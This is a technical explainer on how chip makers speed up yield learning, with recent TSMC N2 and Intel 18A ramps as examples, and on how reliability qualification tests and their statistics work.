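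To find the layer, specialists strip the chip down or cut a thin slice through the suspect spot and look at it under an electron microscope. This failure analysis can take several weeks, according to Semiconductor Digest. It also destroys the sample, so the team must choose carefully where to look. A processor has no neat grid of addresses, so software works back from the failed tests to a list of possible locations. Cortez and Jothi, in *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*, write that these lists can be noisy, that teams often pass the data on by hand, and that the laboratory's findings may never reach the software that produced the list. Their article promotes a more automated method, but their complaint matches the delays at outsourced laboratories.

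Once engineers have seen the gap in the metal, they need a hypothesis about its cause. For example, residue from the etching step may stop the metal from sticking, and a longer clean might remove it. To test this, they run a split-lot experiment, in which half the wafers in a lot get the longer clean and then rejoin the rest. Differences between lots affect both halves equally, so they don't distort the comparison, but differences between wafers within the lot still can.

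If the longer clean raises yield and harms nothing else, it becomes part of the standard recipe. Bohn and Lapré say in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* that fabs make no change without such a test, because the process is so complex.

Under assumed but plausible conditions, the cycle takes about 110 days. A priority lot needs 50 days to reach the final test in a 100-layer process, analysis takes three weeks, and planning takes four days. If the clean comes at layer 30, the split lot needs another 35 days to finish. Analysis and planning take less than a quarter of the total.

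### Short loops

Most of those last 35 days go to layers unrelated to contacts. A short loop is an experiment that runs only part of the process, sometimes a single layer, and then measures the result.

Bohn and Lapré work through an example with 30 layers, two days per layer and a suspected fault in layer 10. By splitting a lot already at that layer, engineers avoid 18 days of earlier processing. If they finish the wafers before measuring them, they still wait 42 days after the split. If a test structure lets them measure the effect straight after layer 10, they have an answer in a few days. The answer is also clearer, because variation in finished wafers comes from all 30 layers.

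Short loops were first used mostly for the wiring, where simple chains and combs of metal make good test structures. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes how a team extended them to the gates, the contacts and the isolation between transistors, and used them to find random and systematic faults quickly.

A short loop works only if engineers know what to measure and later steps do not change the result. A film that looks perfect after layer 10 may react with its neighbour during a heat treatment at layer 40. A partial wafer also cannot show how fast a finished processor runs, so Bohn and Lapré advise engineers to watch the speed tests of the first production lots made with the new method. They report a similar problem at Bekaert, a maker of steel wire, where results from a central laboratory on average slowed learning in the factories because the laboratory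 differed too much from a full production line.

For a new device, short loops can replace many full-length cycles but not all. Engineers still have to build the complete chip to find faults that arise between steps, and each build takes a full pass through the fab.

### Fixes that overlap and fixes that cannot

A fab starts new trial lots before earlier ones finish. If it starts one every day and each takes 50 days, engineers get a new result every day once the first lot comes out. Bohn and Lapré estimate that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at a time. In their example, a project has a weekly quota of five normal lots and two hot lots, which engineers divide among the questions they want to answer.

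Overlapping trials saves time when the faults are independent. Suppose a process has ten faults, and each fix needs one 50-day trial. If engineers can see all ten faults at the start, they can launch one trial a day and have the last result after 59 days. If they can see each fault only after fixing the one before, the ten trials take 500 days and use the same number of wafers.

This dependence makes N in the formula larger than one. A company can sometimes avoid repeated passes by spending more on wafers and trying every combination of remedies in advance. For five dependent faults with three possible remedies each, that would take 3⁵ = 243 lots, or about 6,000 wafers, in a single pass. But engineers can only do this if they can list the remedies before they have seen the faults. Good predictions would help greatly, but they are hardest to make for a device that nobody has built before.

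A fab also gets results sooner from fixes made later in the process. It can apply a fix at layer 80 to wafers that have already reached layer 79 and see the result in about ten days. A fix at layer 5 takes almost the full 50 days.

### How one fault hides another

A chip works only if it has none of the faults that can ruin it, so the fractions of chips that survive each fault multiply. If fault A ruins 95 percent of the 600 chips on a wafer and fault B ruins 20 percent of the rest, about 24 chips work. Halving the losses from B raises that number to 27, but chance alone changes the count by about five from one wafer to the next, so engineers could not detect the improvement from a single wafer. If they removed A first, halving the losses from B would raise the count from 480 to 540, a gain well above the chance variation of about ten.

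Some faults hide others. While a contact is open, no current reaches the transistor below it, so engineers cannot measure whether that transistor leaks. When they repair the contact, the leak looks like a new fault. Separate test structures can expose some hidden faults sooner, for instance by giving the transistor a large contact that is easy to make.

*Rapid learning in high velocity environments* (Weber, 2003), a doctoral thesis at MIT, models a chip process from development to the end of its life. In the model, overall performance depends on the weakest part. An organisation works on that part until another is weaker, then moves on to that one. Weber concluded that progress is likely to come in jumps, with substantial engineering before the product is released. This conclusion comes from a model, but it fits the product whose yield stayed near zero for months, because a team can remove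 several faults in that time and still have no working chips.

### When wafers are the limit

Late in a process's life, engineers have fixed the big faults and are looking for small gains. Bohn says that most improvements after the first year are between 0.5 and 3 percent, relative to the existing yield. He wanted to know how often a split-lot experiment would miss a gain that small.

He had the yields of individual wafers from each of his five plants, at up to five dates. He drew wafers at random from one real lot and split them into two groups of up to 12, as if one group had received a change that did nothing. Any difference between the groups was noise. He did this hundreds of times for each plant and date, then added a true gain to one group and counted how often that group still came out worse. A rate of 50 percent would be no better than tossing a coin.

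| True gain in yield | Missed in the best plant | Missed in the worst plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 47% |
| 3% | 19% | 41% |
| 10% | 3% | 23% |

If the yields of single wafers vary by a fraction s, the difference between the average yields of two groups of N wafers varies by about s × √(2/N). In Bohn's plants s was typically 0.2, so with 12 wafers in each group the difference varies by about 8 percent, and a gain of 3 percent is easy to miss.

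Using four times as many wafers in an experiment only halves the noise. Bohn calculated that, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain, the quietest plant would need 41 lots and the noisiest would need 630 lots, or about 15,000 wafers. One plant with a noise level between these would have had to devote seven weeks of a product's output to a single experiment. He recommended short loops and direct measurements of the cause, which avoid much of the noise.

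The data are more than 30 years old, and today's more automated fabs may be less noisy. But the true figures for the plant that came out best were probably worse, because Bohn left out its noisiest period and the engineer who supplied its data picked lots that had lost few wafers.

The problem is smaller when a device is new, even though Bohn argues that noise is highest then. Raising yield 14-fold would take about 90 successive gains of 3 percent, so many of the early fixes must have been much larger. Even in his worst plant, the effect of a fix that doubles yield would be more than four times the noise with only 24 wafers. Engineers therefore need few wafers to confirm a fix early in development, but finding the cause of a problem is harder.

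### When analysis is the limit

The best evidence on analysis comes from the Berkeley benchmarking programme, which included Leachman and also produced some of the older figures for days per layer. Its researchers collected defect densities over time from fabs around the world, and Hatch and Mowery used these data to study why some fabs improved faster than others.

Appleyard and colleagues summarise the finding that fabs learned faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving, especially on steps that strayed out of tolerance. Hatch and Mowery report in their final paper, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, that new processes drew scarce engineers away from existing ones, which then improved more slowly. If engineers were that scarce, extra analysts, human or AI, would probably have helped. But the studies do not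 separate the hours engineers spent thinking from the hours they spent running trials, and a pure reasoning system could do only the thinking.

Fabs that started a process with many defects struggled to catch up, especially with the smallest features. This could mean that early mistakes cause long delays, or equally that badly run fabs both start badly and learn slowly. Differences between companies remained large even after Hatch and Mowery allowed for the management practices they could measure. Bohn and Lapré saw a wide spread even inside one company, where the output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points ranged from under 10 to more than 200, in disguised units. They attributed the spread partly to better systems for experiments and partly to knowledge from earlier products.

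The Berkeley work also identified practices associated with faster learning, such as having a separate development fab, locating it next to the production fab and using identical equipment in both. But a development fab makes so few wafers that some conditions of mass production never arise in it, which is one reason some memory makers moved processes into production early and finished the learning there.

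Appleyard and colleagues simulated eight processes for the 4-megabit memory chip of around 1990. One early entrant with poor yield paid nearly $14 extra per chip on a basic cost of $15, but entering the market late cost even more because prices fell so quickly. *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing* (Weber, 2002) used a numerical model and found that fast yield learning raised profit more than any other factor, including extra capacity. But Weber's later empirical study, *Characterizing the Economic Value of Organizational Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2013), found that some kinds of learning can lose money, depending on the time and the market. Chip makers have had strong reasons to learn quickly for decades, so the easy savings have probably gone.

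### When cycle time is the limit

Cycle time limits how many passes a team can complete in a year when each pass depends on the results of the last. If a pass takes 50 days and analysing its results takes three weeks, the team completes five a year, and instant analysis would raise that only to seven. If a pass takes the 15 days that Rapidus hopes for, instant analysis would raise the number from ten to 24, so faster fabs would make faster analysis more valuable.

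## How fast have recent ramps gone?

Chip makers keep their yields as secret as their cycle times, so most public evidence on recent ramps comes from yield curves without numbers and from what executives tell investors.

### TSMC's defect curves

In April 2025, two quarters before its N2 node was due to enter mass production, TSMC presented a chart of defect density for N7, N5, N3 and N2. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, the chart aligns the nodes by the start of mass production and runs from three quarters before it to six quarters after. Defect density fell on all four nodes, with N5 improving fastest early on and N7 more gradually. TSMC said N2 had fewer defects than the other three at the same stage, although it was the only one with a new type of transistor.

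Tom's Hardware also wrote that N2's curve starts above N5's. Both statements can be true only if the curves crossed within a quarter. The website says its chart is TSMC data redrawn with ChatGPT, so the chart isn't reliable evidence of whether they did. The website gives no defect density for any node, so readers can't calculate yields. TSMC also decides what counts as a defect and when mass production begins.

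TSMC named production volume and product variety as the main drivers of learning. Volume gives engineers more evidence. Variety exposes systematic faults, because some faults appear only when a customer's chip uses a particular arrangement of wires. N2 had received more tape-outs (finished designs handed over for mask making) than earlier nodes at the same point. Across all its nodes, TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, far more variety than a company that mainly makes its own chips can offer.

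Higher yield also leads to higher volume, because a fab raises output once yield is good enough to make that worthwhile. Hatch and Mowery found that fabs learn through deliberate effort, which suggests that extra wafers help only if engineers have time to study them.

### Before the curves begin

TSMC's chart leaves out most of N2's development. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* covers some of the missing years with results for a 256-megabit memory test chip. It also gives results for A14, the node due in the second half of 2028.

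| Node | Date | Yield of the memory array | Months before mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | April 2023 | over 50% | 30 to 32 |
| N2 | April 2024 | over 80% | 18 to 20 |
| A14 | April 2026 | over 80% | 27 to 32 (planned) |
| A14 | July 2026 | close to 90% | 24 to 29 (planned) |

If A14 keeps to its schedule, it will have passed 80 percent at least seven months earlier in its life than N2 did. Tom's Hardware attributes part of that lead to experience, since A14 uses TSMC's second generation of nanosheets.

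These yields are much higher than a product's would be. A memory array is highly repetitive, so it exposes few of the layout faults that a processor has. It is also small. By the Poisson formula, a chip with ten times its area and the same defect density would yield 11 percent when the array yields 80 percent, and 35 percent when the array yields 90 percent.

By the same formula, a yield of 50 percent means an average of 0.69 killer defects per array and a yield of 80 percent means 0.22, so N2's engineers cut defects by about two thirds in a year. A14 went from roughly 80 to roughly 90 percent in three months, which means its defects fell by about half.

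N2 took at least 30 months to go from an array that worked about half the time to mass production. In 30 months, a team could complete at most 18 consecutive 50-day priority passes, or about 13 if it spent three weeks analysing each one. These are upper limits on N, the number of sequential learning cycles, for the last part of N2's development.

### Learning in several fabs at once

N2 entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025. At a symposium in April 2026, TSMC's senior vice president Hou Yongqing said that five N2 fabs would ramp during the year, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026). The company also said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, but gave no figures. It compared N2 only with N3, though in 2025 it had claimed a lead over three nodes.

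The five "fabs" are phases, or sections, of two sites in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes two programmes that link them. One brings manufacturing staff together with the developers. TSMC credits it with moving N2 into production fabs 20 percent faster than N3, but hasn't said how long either move took. The other gives all the large sites the same recipes, machine settings and measurements, so that a fix found in one phase can be used in the others. TSMC has said little about how either programme works, so part of this description is Tom's Hardware's educated guess.

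Tom's Hardware estimates that N2 capacity will reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that rate, the 15,000 wafers in Bohn's largest experiment would be five days of output, but they would still need their full time in the fab before anyone could compare them. Adding fabs therefore shortens the time needed to gather evidence without shortening processing time. As noted earlier, some knowledge also stays where engineers gained it, which limits how much one fab can learn from another.

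### Intel 18A, claim by claim

Intel's 18A node introduced two big changes at once. Its transistors are gate-all-around, meaning the gate surrounds the silicon on every side, as in TSMC's nanosheets, and the wiring that supplies power moves to the back of the wafer. The first 18A product was Panther Lake, a laptop processor.

According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Intel 18A*, the node had 0.4 defects per square centimetre in August 2024, a figure the website used to dispute reports of a 10 percent yield. Reuters reported much worse results in the summer of 2025, in an article carried by CTech as *Intel's 'Hail Mary' manufacturing push meets harsh reality*. Two people briefed on Intel's test data said that only about 5 percent of Panther Lake chips had met specifications in late 2024, and one of them said the figure had reached about 10 percent by the summer. They also said that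 Panther Lake had about three times too many defects to start high-volume production. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, replied that yields were better than that but gave no number.

Three people told Reuters that Intel used to wait for a yield above 50 percent before ramping and made most of its profit once yields reached 70 to 80 percent. The leaked numbers are consistent with that threshold, because under the Poisson model, tripling the defect density cubes the yield, whatever the size of the chip, and 50 percent cubed is 12.5 percent. The match could be luck, and it doesn't show that the sources are reliable.

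A 5 percent yield for Panther Lake does not fit a density of 0.4 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a chip would have to be about 7.5 cm² to yield only 5 percent, and Panther Lake is much smaller. The two figures probably measure different things. A defect density normally leaves out chips that work but run too slowly, and one of the sources said that Intel could claim a higher yield if it counted chips that missed some performance targets.

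The later statements come from Intel or from analysts who cover it for investors. In October 2025 Zinsner said that yields were good enough to supply Panther Lake but not to earn normal margins. He expected yields to be high enough for normal margins by the end of 2026 and to reach an "industry-acceptable level" in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*. In January 2026 chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that yields matched the company's plan but were "still below where I want them to be", according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). By April he said they were ahead of plan, according to the next edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026).

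In July TechSpot reported that BlueFin, a firm that sells research to investors, had put 18A's defect density near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature nodes. If that is right, a 1 cm² chip would yield about 90 percent, and 18A would have matured months before Zinsner expected. Intel made more modest claims in its July *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), saying that yields were ahead of targets set in March and that the cost of the main Panther Lake model had fallen by about half since January.

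If yield alone had halved the cost, it would have had to double, so it could not have been above 50 percent in January. But Intel also credited shorter cycle times and larger output, so this calculation is only suggestive. At the end of October, Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, still described product margins and programmes for outside customers as unfinished work.

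### What "7 percent a month" could mean

In November 2025 John Pitzer, an Intel vice president, said that 18A yields had been rising by 7 percent a month for seven or eight months. TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025) cites the remark from another website, and it is unclear what the 7 percent refers to. It could mean seven percentage points, which would take a 10 percent yield to 17 percent, or 7 percent of the existing yield, which would take it to 10.7 percent. Intel might also have meant that defects were falling by 7 percent a month, which engineers often find a more natural measure.

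The table starts from the leaked figure of 10 percent, which it places in July 2025, and applies each meaning to it. The last row uses the Poisson formula.

| Meaning of 7% a month | Yield in November 2025 | Months from 10% to 70% | 70% reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven percentage points | 38% | about 9 | April 2026 |
| 7% of the existing yield | 13% | about 29 | December 2027 |
| 7% fewer defects | 18% | about 26 | September 2027 |

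If a gain of 7% a month means percentage points, going from 10% to 70% takes 60 ÷ 7, or about nine months. If it means relative growth, the same ramp takes ln 7 ÷ ln 1.07, or about 29 months.

If Pitzer meant seven percentage points a month, yield would have reached at least 21 percent by July 2025, even if it was zero when the climb began in April. The leaked figure was 10 percent, so either he did not mean points or the leaked figure was too low, as Zinsner said at the time.

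Weak evidence favours the defect reading. A fall from 0.4 defects per square centimetre in August 2024 to about 0.1 in July 2026 works out at 6 percent a month, close to Pitzer's number. Both densities are uncertain, though, because one is a figure that a news site repeated and the other is an analyst's estimate.

### Why yield can rise every month

Monthly gains are possible even though a wafer takes about four months to make, because the fab finishes wafers every day, and each one includes the fixes engineers had made by the time it reached the relevant step. Wafers finished in November reflect decisions made from July onwards, and those finished in December reflect another month of decisions. A fix to an early step still takes about four months to show up in finished wafers.

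A single fix can raise yield for several months in a row. Suppose a type of machine used at every layer sheds particles, and engineers replace the faulty part in all of these machines on one day. Wafers made entirely after the repair will have 0.2 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.4. A wafer that leaves the fab 30 days after the repair went through three quarters of its layers before it, so it still has 0.35. The defect density falls to 0.3 after 60 days, 0.25 after 90 days and 0.2 after 120 days. The yield of a 1 cm² chip rises from 67 percent to 70, 74, 78 and 82 percent, or about four points a month.

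For the same reason, a published yield describes the process as it was some time ago. A yield of 10 percent in the summer of 2025 would come from wafers that Intel started in the spring, around the beginning of risk production in April. In January 2026 Intel said that server wafers it had begun to favour in the third quarter of 2025 would not come out of the fab until late in the first quarter of 2026. That is a delay of at least five months, though Intel may have made the switch gradually.

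Even while overlapping experiments raise yield every month, engineers still have to wait for one result before trying a fix that depends on it.

### How the stages overlap

According to TSMC's annual report, the company introduced N3X, a version of N3 for high-performance computing, in 2023, finished qualifying it in 2024 and began volume production in 2025. The report gives only years, so this sequence could have taken anywhere from just over one year to nearly three. N4X, a high-performance computing version of the older N5 family, took about three years, from 2021 to 2024.

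TSMC began volume production of the first N3 in 2022, N3E in 2023, N3P in 2024 and N3X in 2025, and it planned to start N3C in 2026. N3X went through its stages in order, but while engineers were qualifying it, fabs were already making large numbers of wafers with nearly the same transistors and wiring. Any defect they eliminated there no longer affected N3X. Engineers working on a wholly new device have no similar version already in production to learn from.

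TSMC shortened the schedule further for N2 by overlapping the stages during 2025, so some of the testing no longer counted toward Q in the formula for development time.

Intel went faster still with 18A. It began risk production in April 2025 and had three Panther Lake models on sale by the end of the year. At 120 days per wafer, eight months allows two full passes, so lessons from the first finished risk wafers could have shaped only one more full-length generation before the launch. Intel presumably also had faster priority lots and short loops. It has since started risk production of 18A-P, an improved version, while 18A is still ramping. In the second quarter of 2026, more than a year before risk production of 14A, Intel committed to high-volume production of that node in 2028.

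Overlap costs money because the maker pays for wafers that a more cautious schedule would not have started. Intel's foundry division lost about $8.9 billion in the four quarters to September 2026. Intel says the division bears most of the cost of 18A's early ramp, though the loss also has other causes. In the latest quarter the division lost $1.9 billion, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* reports that Intel attributed the improvement partly to better yields and shorter cycle times.

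### What kind of benchmark these ramps are

Two of the best recent curves belong to nodes that introduced a new type of transistor, even though such a change might be expected to slow a ramp. TSMC says that N2 beat its FinFET predecessors. Intel's benchmark is 22 nm, which introduced Tri-Gate. In August 2026 Zinsner said that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any earlier node and that Intel had "not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. The website cautions that inspection machines have improved so much since around 2010 that Intel may now count different things as defects.

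The new transistors probably did not slow these ramps, because their makers had solved most of the problems before the ramps began. Tri-Gate transistors were in development for about seven years before their test chip, and gate-all-around transistors took longer. A curve that begins three quarters before mass production shows only the end of that work.

The ramps had other advantages that a new device would lack. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's N3 reuses 85 to 90 percent of the machines that make N5, so its engineers already knew how most of the equipment behaves. A device made from an unfamiliar material might need machines that no fab has ever run in volume. TSMC also spent about $8 billion, or 6.5 percent of its revenue, on research and development in 2025, and customers brought it designs before the process was ready. Intel puts its spending on American factories and tools from 2021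 to 2026 at close to $100 billion.

Even with that money, 18A had a hard start. The people who spoke to Reuters blamed the decision to launch several unproven technologies at once and on an aggressive schedule. TSMC changed the transistor first, in N2, and left the move of power wiring to the back of the wafer for a later node, A16. Making fewer changes at once leaves fewer faults that can mask one another, but two companies are too few to show that this explains the difference. Intel also had less practice with EUV, which accounted for less than 1 percent of its wafers in 2023.

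N2 took 30 months or more to go from about 50% yield on a memory array of 256 million cells to mass production. For a wholly new device, that is therefore closer to a best case than to an average, and it leaves out the time needed to reach 50% yield.

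## What does reliability qualification prove, and how long does it take?

Yield measures how many chips work when the maker first tests them, while reliability measures how many still work years later. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares quality to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture. The usual life test ages a sample of chips quickly and takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Qualification has a reputation for taking years, but most of the extra time goes to things other than the test.

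### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

A chip's failure rate is the chance that it fails in the next hour, given that it has lasted until now. The rates are tiny, so engineers measure them in FIT, the number of failures per billion device-hours. A device-hour is one chip running for one hour. At 10 FIT, a chip that runs non-stop for ten years has about a 0.09 percent chance of failing.

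Plotted against age, the failure rate looks like a bathtub: high at first, then low and flat, then rising.

Early failures come from defects too small for the final test to catch. For example, a particle may have narrowed a wire without breaking it, and the wire then fails within weeks. The failure rate falls as fewer of these weak chips remain in use. Makers can catch many of them with burn-in, a short run at high temperature. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), an international test standard, mentions burn-in as a screen for early failures. Lowering the defect density through cleaner processing tends to reduce early failures and raise yield.

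Random failures are equally likely at any age. A surge of static electricity can cause one, and so can a weak spot that gives way at an unpredictable time. Wear-out, by contrast, affects every chip. Ordinary use slowly damages the materials, and the failure rate climbs as chips reach their limits.

One formula, the Weibull distribution, can describe each part of the bathtub:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / η)^β)

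F(t) is the share of chips that have failed by age t, and η is the age at which 63 percent have failed. The failure rate falls with age if the exponent β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1.

### How chips wear out

Dielectric breakdown destroys the insulating film between a transistor's gate and the silicon beneath it. The film is a few nanometres thick at most, so one volt across it creates a field of millions of volts per centimetre. The field strains the chemical bonds in the film, so heat breaks them more easily. Once enough broken bonds form a path across the film, current flows through and the film shorts. The insulation between wires can fail in a similar way.

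Bias temperature instability slows a transistor but doesn't stop it from working. While the chip is hot and the gate is on, electric charge gets trapped at the boundary between the silicon and the insulator. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, and eventually the circuit is too slow for the chip's clock. Some of the damage reverses when the voltage is removed, so engineers underestimate it if they wait too long to measure.

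Hot carriers are electrons that become unusually fast in the strong field at one end of a conducting transistor. A few hit hard enough to damage the boundary or lodge in the insulator, with much the same result. At least in older transistors, cold makes this worse, because atoms vibrate less in cool silicon and electrons lose less energy to them.

Electromigration damages a chip's wires because moving electrons push metal atoms along with them. Where more atoms leave than arrive, a hole grows until it blocks the current. Atoms that pile up elsewhere create pressure that can crack the insulation and short-circuit two wires.

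Fixing one failure mechanism can worsen another. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025), a lecture by an engineer at the foundry Tower Semiconductor, reports that transistors with a higher switching voltage suffer less from bias temperature instability but more from hot carriers. An engineer who adjusts the transistor to pass one test may therefore have to repeat the other.

### Speeding up the ageing

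Most of these processes need heat to push atoms or charges over an energy barrier, the activation energy. The Arrhenius relation, which chemists use for reaction rates, gives the acceleration factor for a test at a higher temperature:

AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). For a test at 125 °C and use at 55 °C, an activation energy of 0.7 eV gives a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to nearly nine years of use. At 0.3 eV the factor is only 6.5, and the same test is equivalent to about nine months.

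Engineers use both values. JEDEC, the industry's main standards body, uses 0.7 eV in the worked example in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), better known as JESD47. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023), a set of NASA slides, uses 0.3 eV in an example of a ten-year mission. A NASA guideline in *Commercial Parts Technology Qualification Processes* (Cooper, 2013) allows burn-in for either 240 hours at 125 °C or 1,560 hours at 70 °C, which implies 0.4 eV. Any single value is a simplification, because each failure mechanism has its own energy barrier.

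Extra voltage speeds up breakdown further. In *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a review for a consortium of chip makers, Blish and Durrant (2000) favoured a model in which a film's life falls exponentially as the field rises. They limited it to silicon dioxide films thicker than about 4 nanometres and said its accuracy for thinner ones was unknown. Gates have since become thinner and changed material, so engineers have had to fit new models.

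For electromigration, engineers use Black's equation:

lifetime = A × (J − Jc)^(−N) × exp(Ea / kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. Jc is a threshold below which the wire does not fail, because the piled-up atoms push back. A is a constant that depends on the metal and process. N is about 2 if most of the wire's life passes before a hole forms, and about 1 if most of it passes while the hole grows.

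Suppose a wire lasts 1,000 hours at its normal temperature but ten times its normal current, and that Jc is small enough to ignore. In normal use, it should last 100,000 hours (about 11 years) if N is 2, but only 10,000 hours (a little over one year) if N is 1. Blish and Durrant warn that a large test current also heats the wire, which can make N look much larger than 2. An engineer who overlooks this heating will predict too long a life.

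Engineers therefore have to measure N and Ea for each process by testing structures under a grid of conditions and fitting the model to the results. For example, if half the wires fail within 23 hours at 350 °C, 100 hours at 300 °C and 570 hours at 250 °C, the ratios between these times give an activation energy of 0.9 eV. The 250 °C test takes 25 times as long as the 350 °C test, but it is the most informative because it is closest to real operating conditions.

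Whole chips cannot withstand such heat, and even simpler tests have a temperature limit. JEDEC cautions that a hot storage test can cause holes to form where two metals meet, which would not happen in normal use. Above 180 °C, the test can also suppress stress migration, the slow movement of metal under mechanical strain, and so miss a real weakness.

### Test structures first, then a whole chip

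JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2018), known as JEP001, divide the qualification of a new process into two levels.

Level 1 covers wear-out. The foundry builds special structures, such as long wires, capacitors and single transistors, and stresses each one until it fails or drifts too far. Many of these tests need no packaging because engineers can probe the structures on the wafer. Chen notes that the guidelines set out methods but no pass or fail values. The foundry and its customers decide how long a chip must last. According to Shauly, 100,000 hours (about 11 years) is a common target for consumer products, though chip designers often accept seven or even five years. Other markets require ten years, and some up to 20.

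Level 2 tests a working chip called the technology qualification vehicle. It usually contains large arrays of SRAM, the same kind of memory engineers use to find yield faults. Shauly lists arrays of 2 megabits at 180 nm and 512 megabits at 16 nm. Engineers run a life test on the chip at high temperature and voltage, and also test its resistance to humidity, repeated heating and cooling, and static electricity.

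Both levels of testing are needed. Separate structures show how each part ages but can miss faults that arise when the parts work together. The working chip can expose those faults, but its life test normally ends before anything wears out. In JESD47, JEDEC notes that passing its qualification tests does not necessarily prove the lifetime that a particular use requires, and it advises makers to add wear-out data from the wafer.

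JESD47 also sets the usual life test for level 2. The maker runs 231 chips, 77 from each of three lots, for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more and at or above the highest voltage in the chip's specification, and none may fail. The lots must not be consecutive, because consecutive lots could share the same favorable conditions by chance. All the samples must come from the site and process that will make the product. These rules are from the 2009 edition. Chen's slides give the same sample size and duration for a later edition, and the current edition is JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025).

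### What 231 chips can prove

If each chip fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that one survives T hours is exp(−λT). The chance that n chips all survive is exp(−λnT), so only the product n × T matters. Here that product is 231 × 1,000, or 231,000 device-hours.

A test without failures can't show that λ is zero, but it makes high values unlikely. At 60 percent confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had a 40 percent chance:

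exp(−λnT) = 0.4

λ = −ln(0.4) / (nT) = 0.916 / 231,000 = 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Chen's figure of 3,967 FIT applies to a chip at 125 °C. Dividing it by the acceleration factor gives the limit on the failure rate in normal use.

| Confidence | At 125 °C | At 55 °C, if Ea = 0.7 eV | At 55 °C, if Ea = 0.3 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,967 FIT | 51 FIT | 614 FIT |
| 90% | 9,968 FIT | 128 FIT | 1,543 FIT |

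At 51 FIT, about 0.45 percent of chips would fail in ten years of continuous use, and at 614 FIT about 5 percent would. An operator with 100,000 chips would lose one every eight days at 51 FIT and three every two days at 614 FIT. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because the activation energy comes from other experiments or from convention.

The true rate may be far below the limit. Chen notes that makers of high-volume parts supplement the results from 231 chips with earlier qualification data and continuous monitoring of the production line. The usual US military life test, with 45 chips, establishes only that the rate is below 20,362 FIT at 60 percent confidence. Military suppliers make few parts and rely more on screening.

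To show a failure rate of 10 FIT at 60 percent confidence, a maker needs testing equivalent to 0.916 ÷ 10⁻⁸, or about 92 million, device-hours of normal use with no failures. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, that takes 1,180 chips for 1,000 hours or 11,800 chips for 100 hours. At 0.3 eV, it takes about 14,200 chips for 1,000 hours. A single failure raises the required device-hours and chip counts 2.2-fold.

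### When more chips can replace time

Swapping hours for chips works because a constant failure rate makes every device-hour equally informative. It breaks down when the rate changes with age.

Under the Weibull formula, the chance that all n chips survive is exp(−n × (T/η)^β), so the strength of the evidence depends on n × T^β. A test cut from 1,000 hours to 100 needs 10^β times as many chips to give equally strong evidence. The values of β below are illustrative.

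| Type of failure | β | Chips needed for 100 hours to match 231 chips for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 730 |
| Random | 1 | 2,310 |
| Wear-out | 3 | 231,000 |
| Sharper wear-out | 5 | 23 million |

Suppose a fault with an activation energy of 0.7 eV kills every chip between its fifth and sixth year at 55 °C. Testing 11,800 chips for 100 hours would cover 11 months of use and find nothing, while testing 231 chips for 1,000 hours would cover nearly nine years, and all of them would fail. To shorten a wear-out test safely, engineers need harsher conditions and a model they trust, which is hard to achieve for a material whose failure modes are still unknown.

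Tests for early failures, by contrast, are short but need many chips. JEDEC allows 48 to 168 hours at 125 °C. To show at 60 percent confidence that fewer than 1,000 chips per million fail early, a maker must test 916 chips without a failure, or 2,022 if one fails. With no failures, a limit of 100 per million takes 9,163 chips, so a limit of one per million would take over 900,000. The engineering society SAE therefore calls this approach unfeasible, in both cost and time, for car makers who want fewer than 10 failures per million.

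The test also requires circuit boards to hold the chips in the oven. Chavali (2018), in *Design & Implementation of Universal or Common BIBs Methodology*, a talk at a workshop on burn-in and testing, says that bigger, denser chips and harsher test conditions make these boards expensive. Large early-life samples need many of them. A company can overcome this constraint by spending more, and Chavali suggests designing one board to fit two or three products.

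### Why six weeks can become years

The life test can't begin until the third lot is finished and packaged. The table below adds up the time in two cases. In the hurried case, lots start a week apart, move through the fab as priority lots in 50 days and spend two weeks in packaging. In the ordinary case, lots start a month apart, take 120 days in the fab and spend the full six weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association allowed for assembly, testing and packaging. The gaps between lots are assumptions, because JEDEC does not specify the spacing.

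| | Hurried (days) | Ordinary (days) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the first lot to the start of the third | 14 | 60 |
| Cycle time | 50 | 120 |
| Packaging | 14 | 42 |
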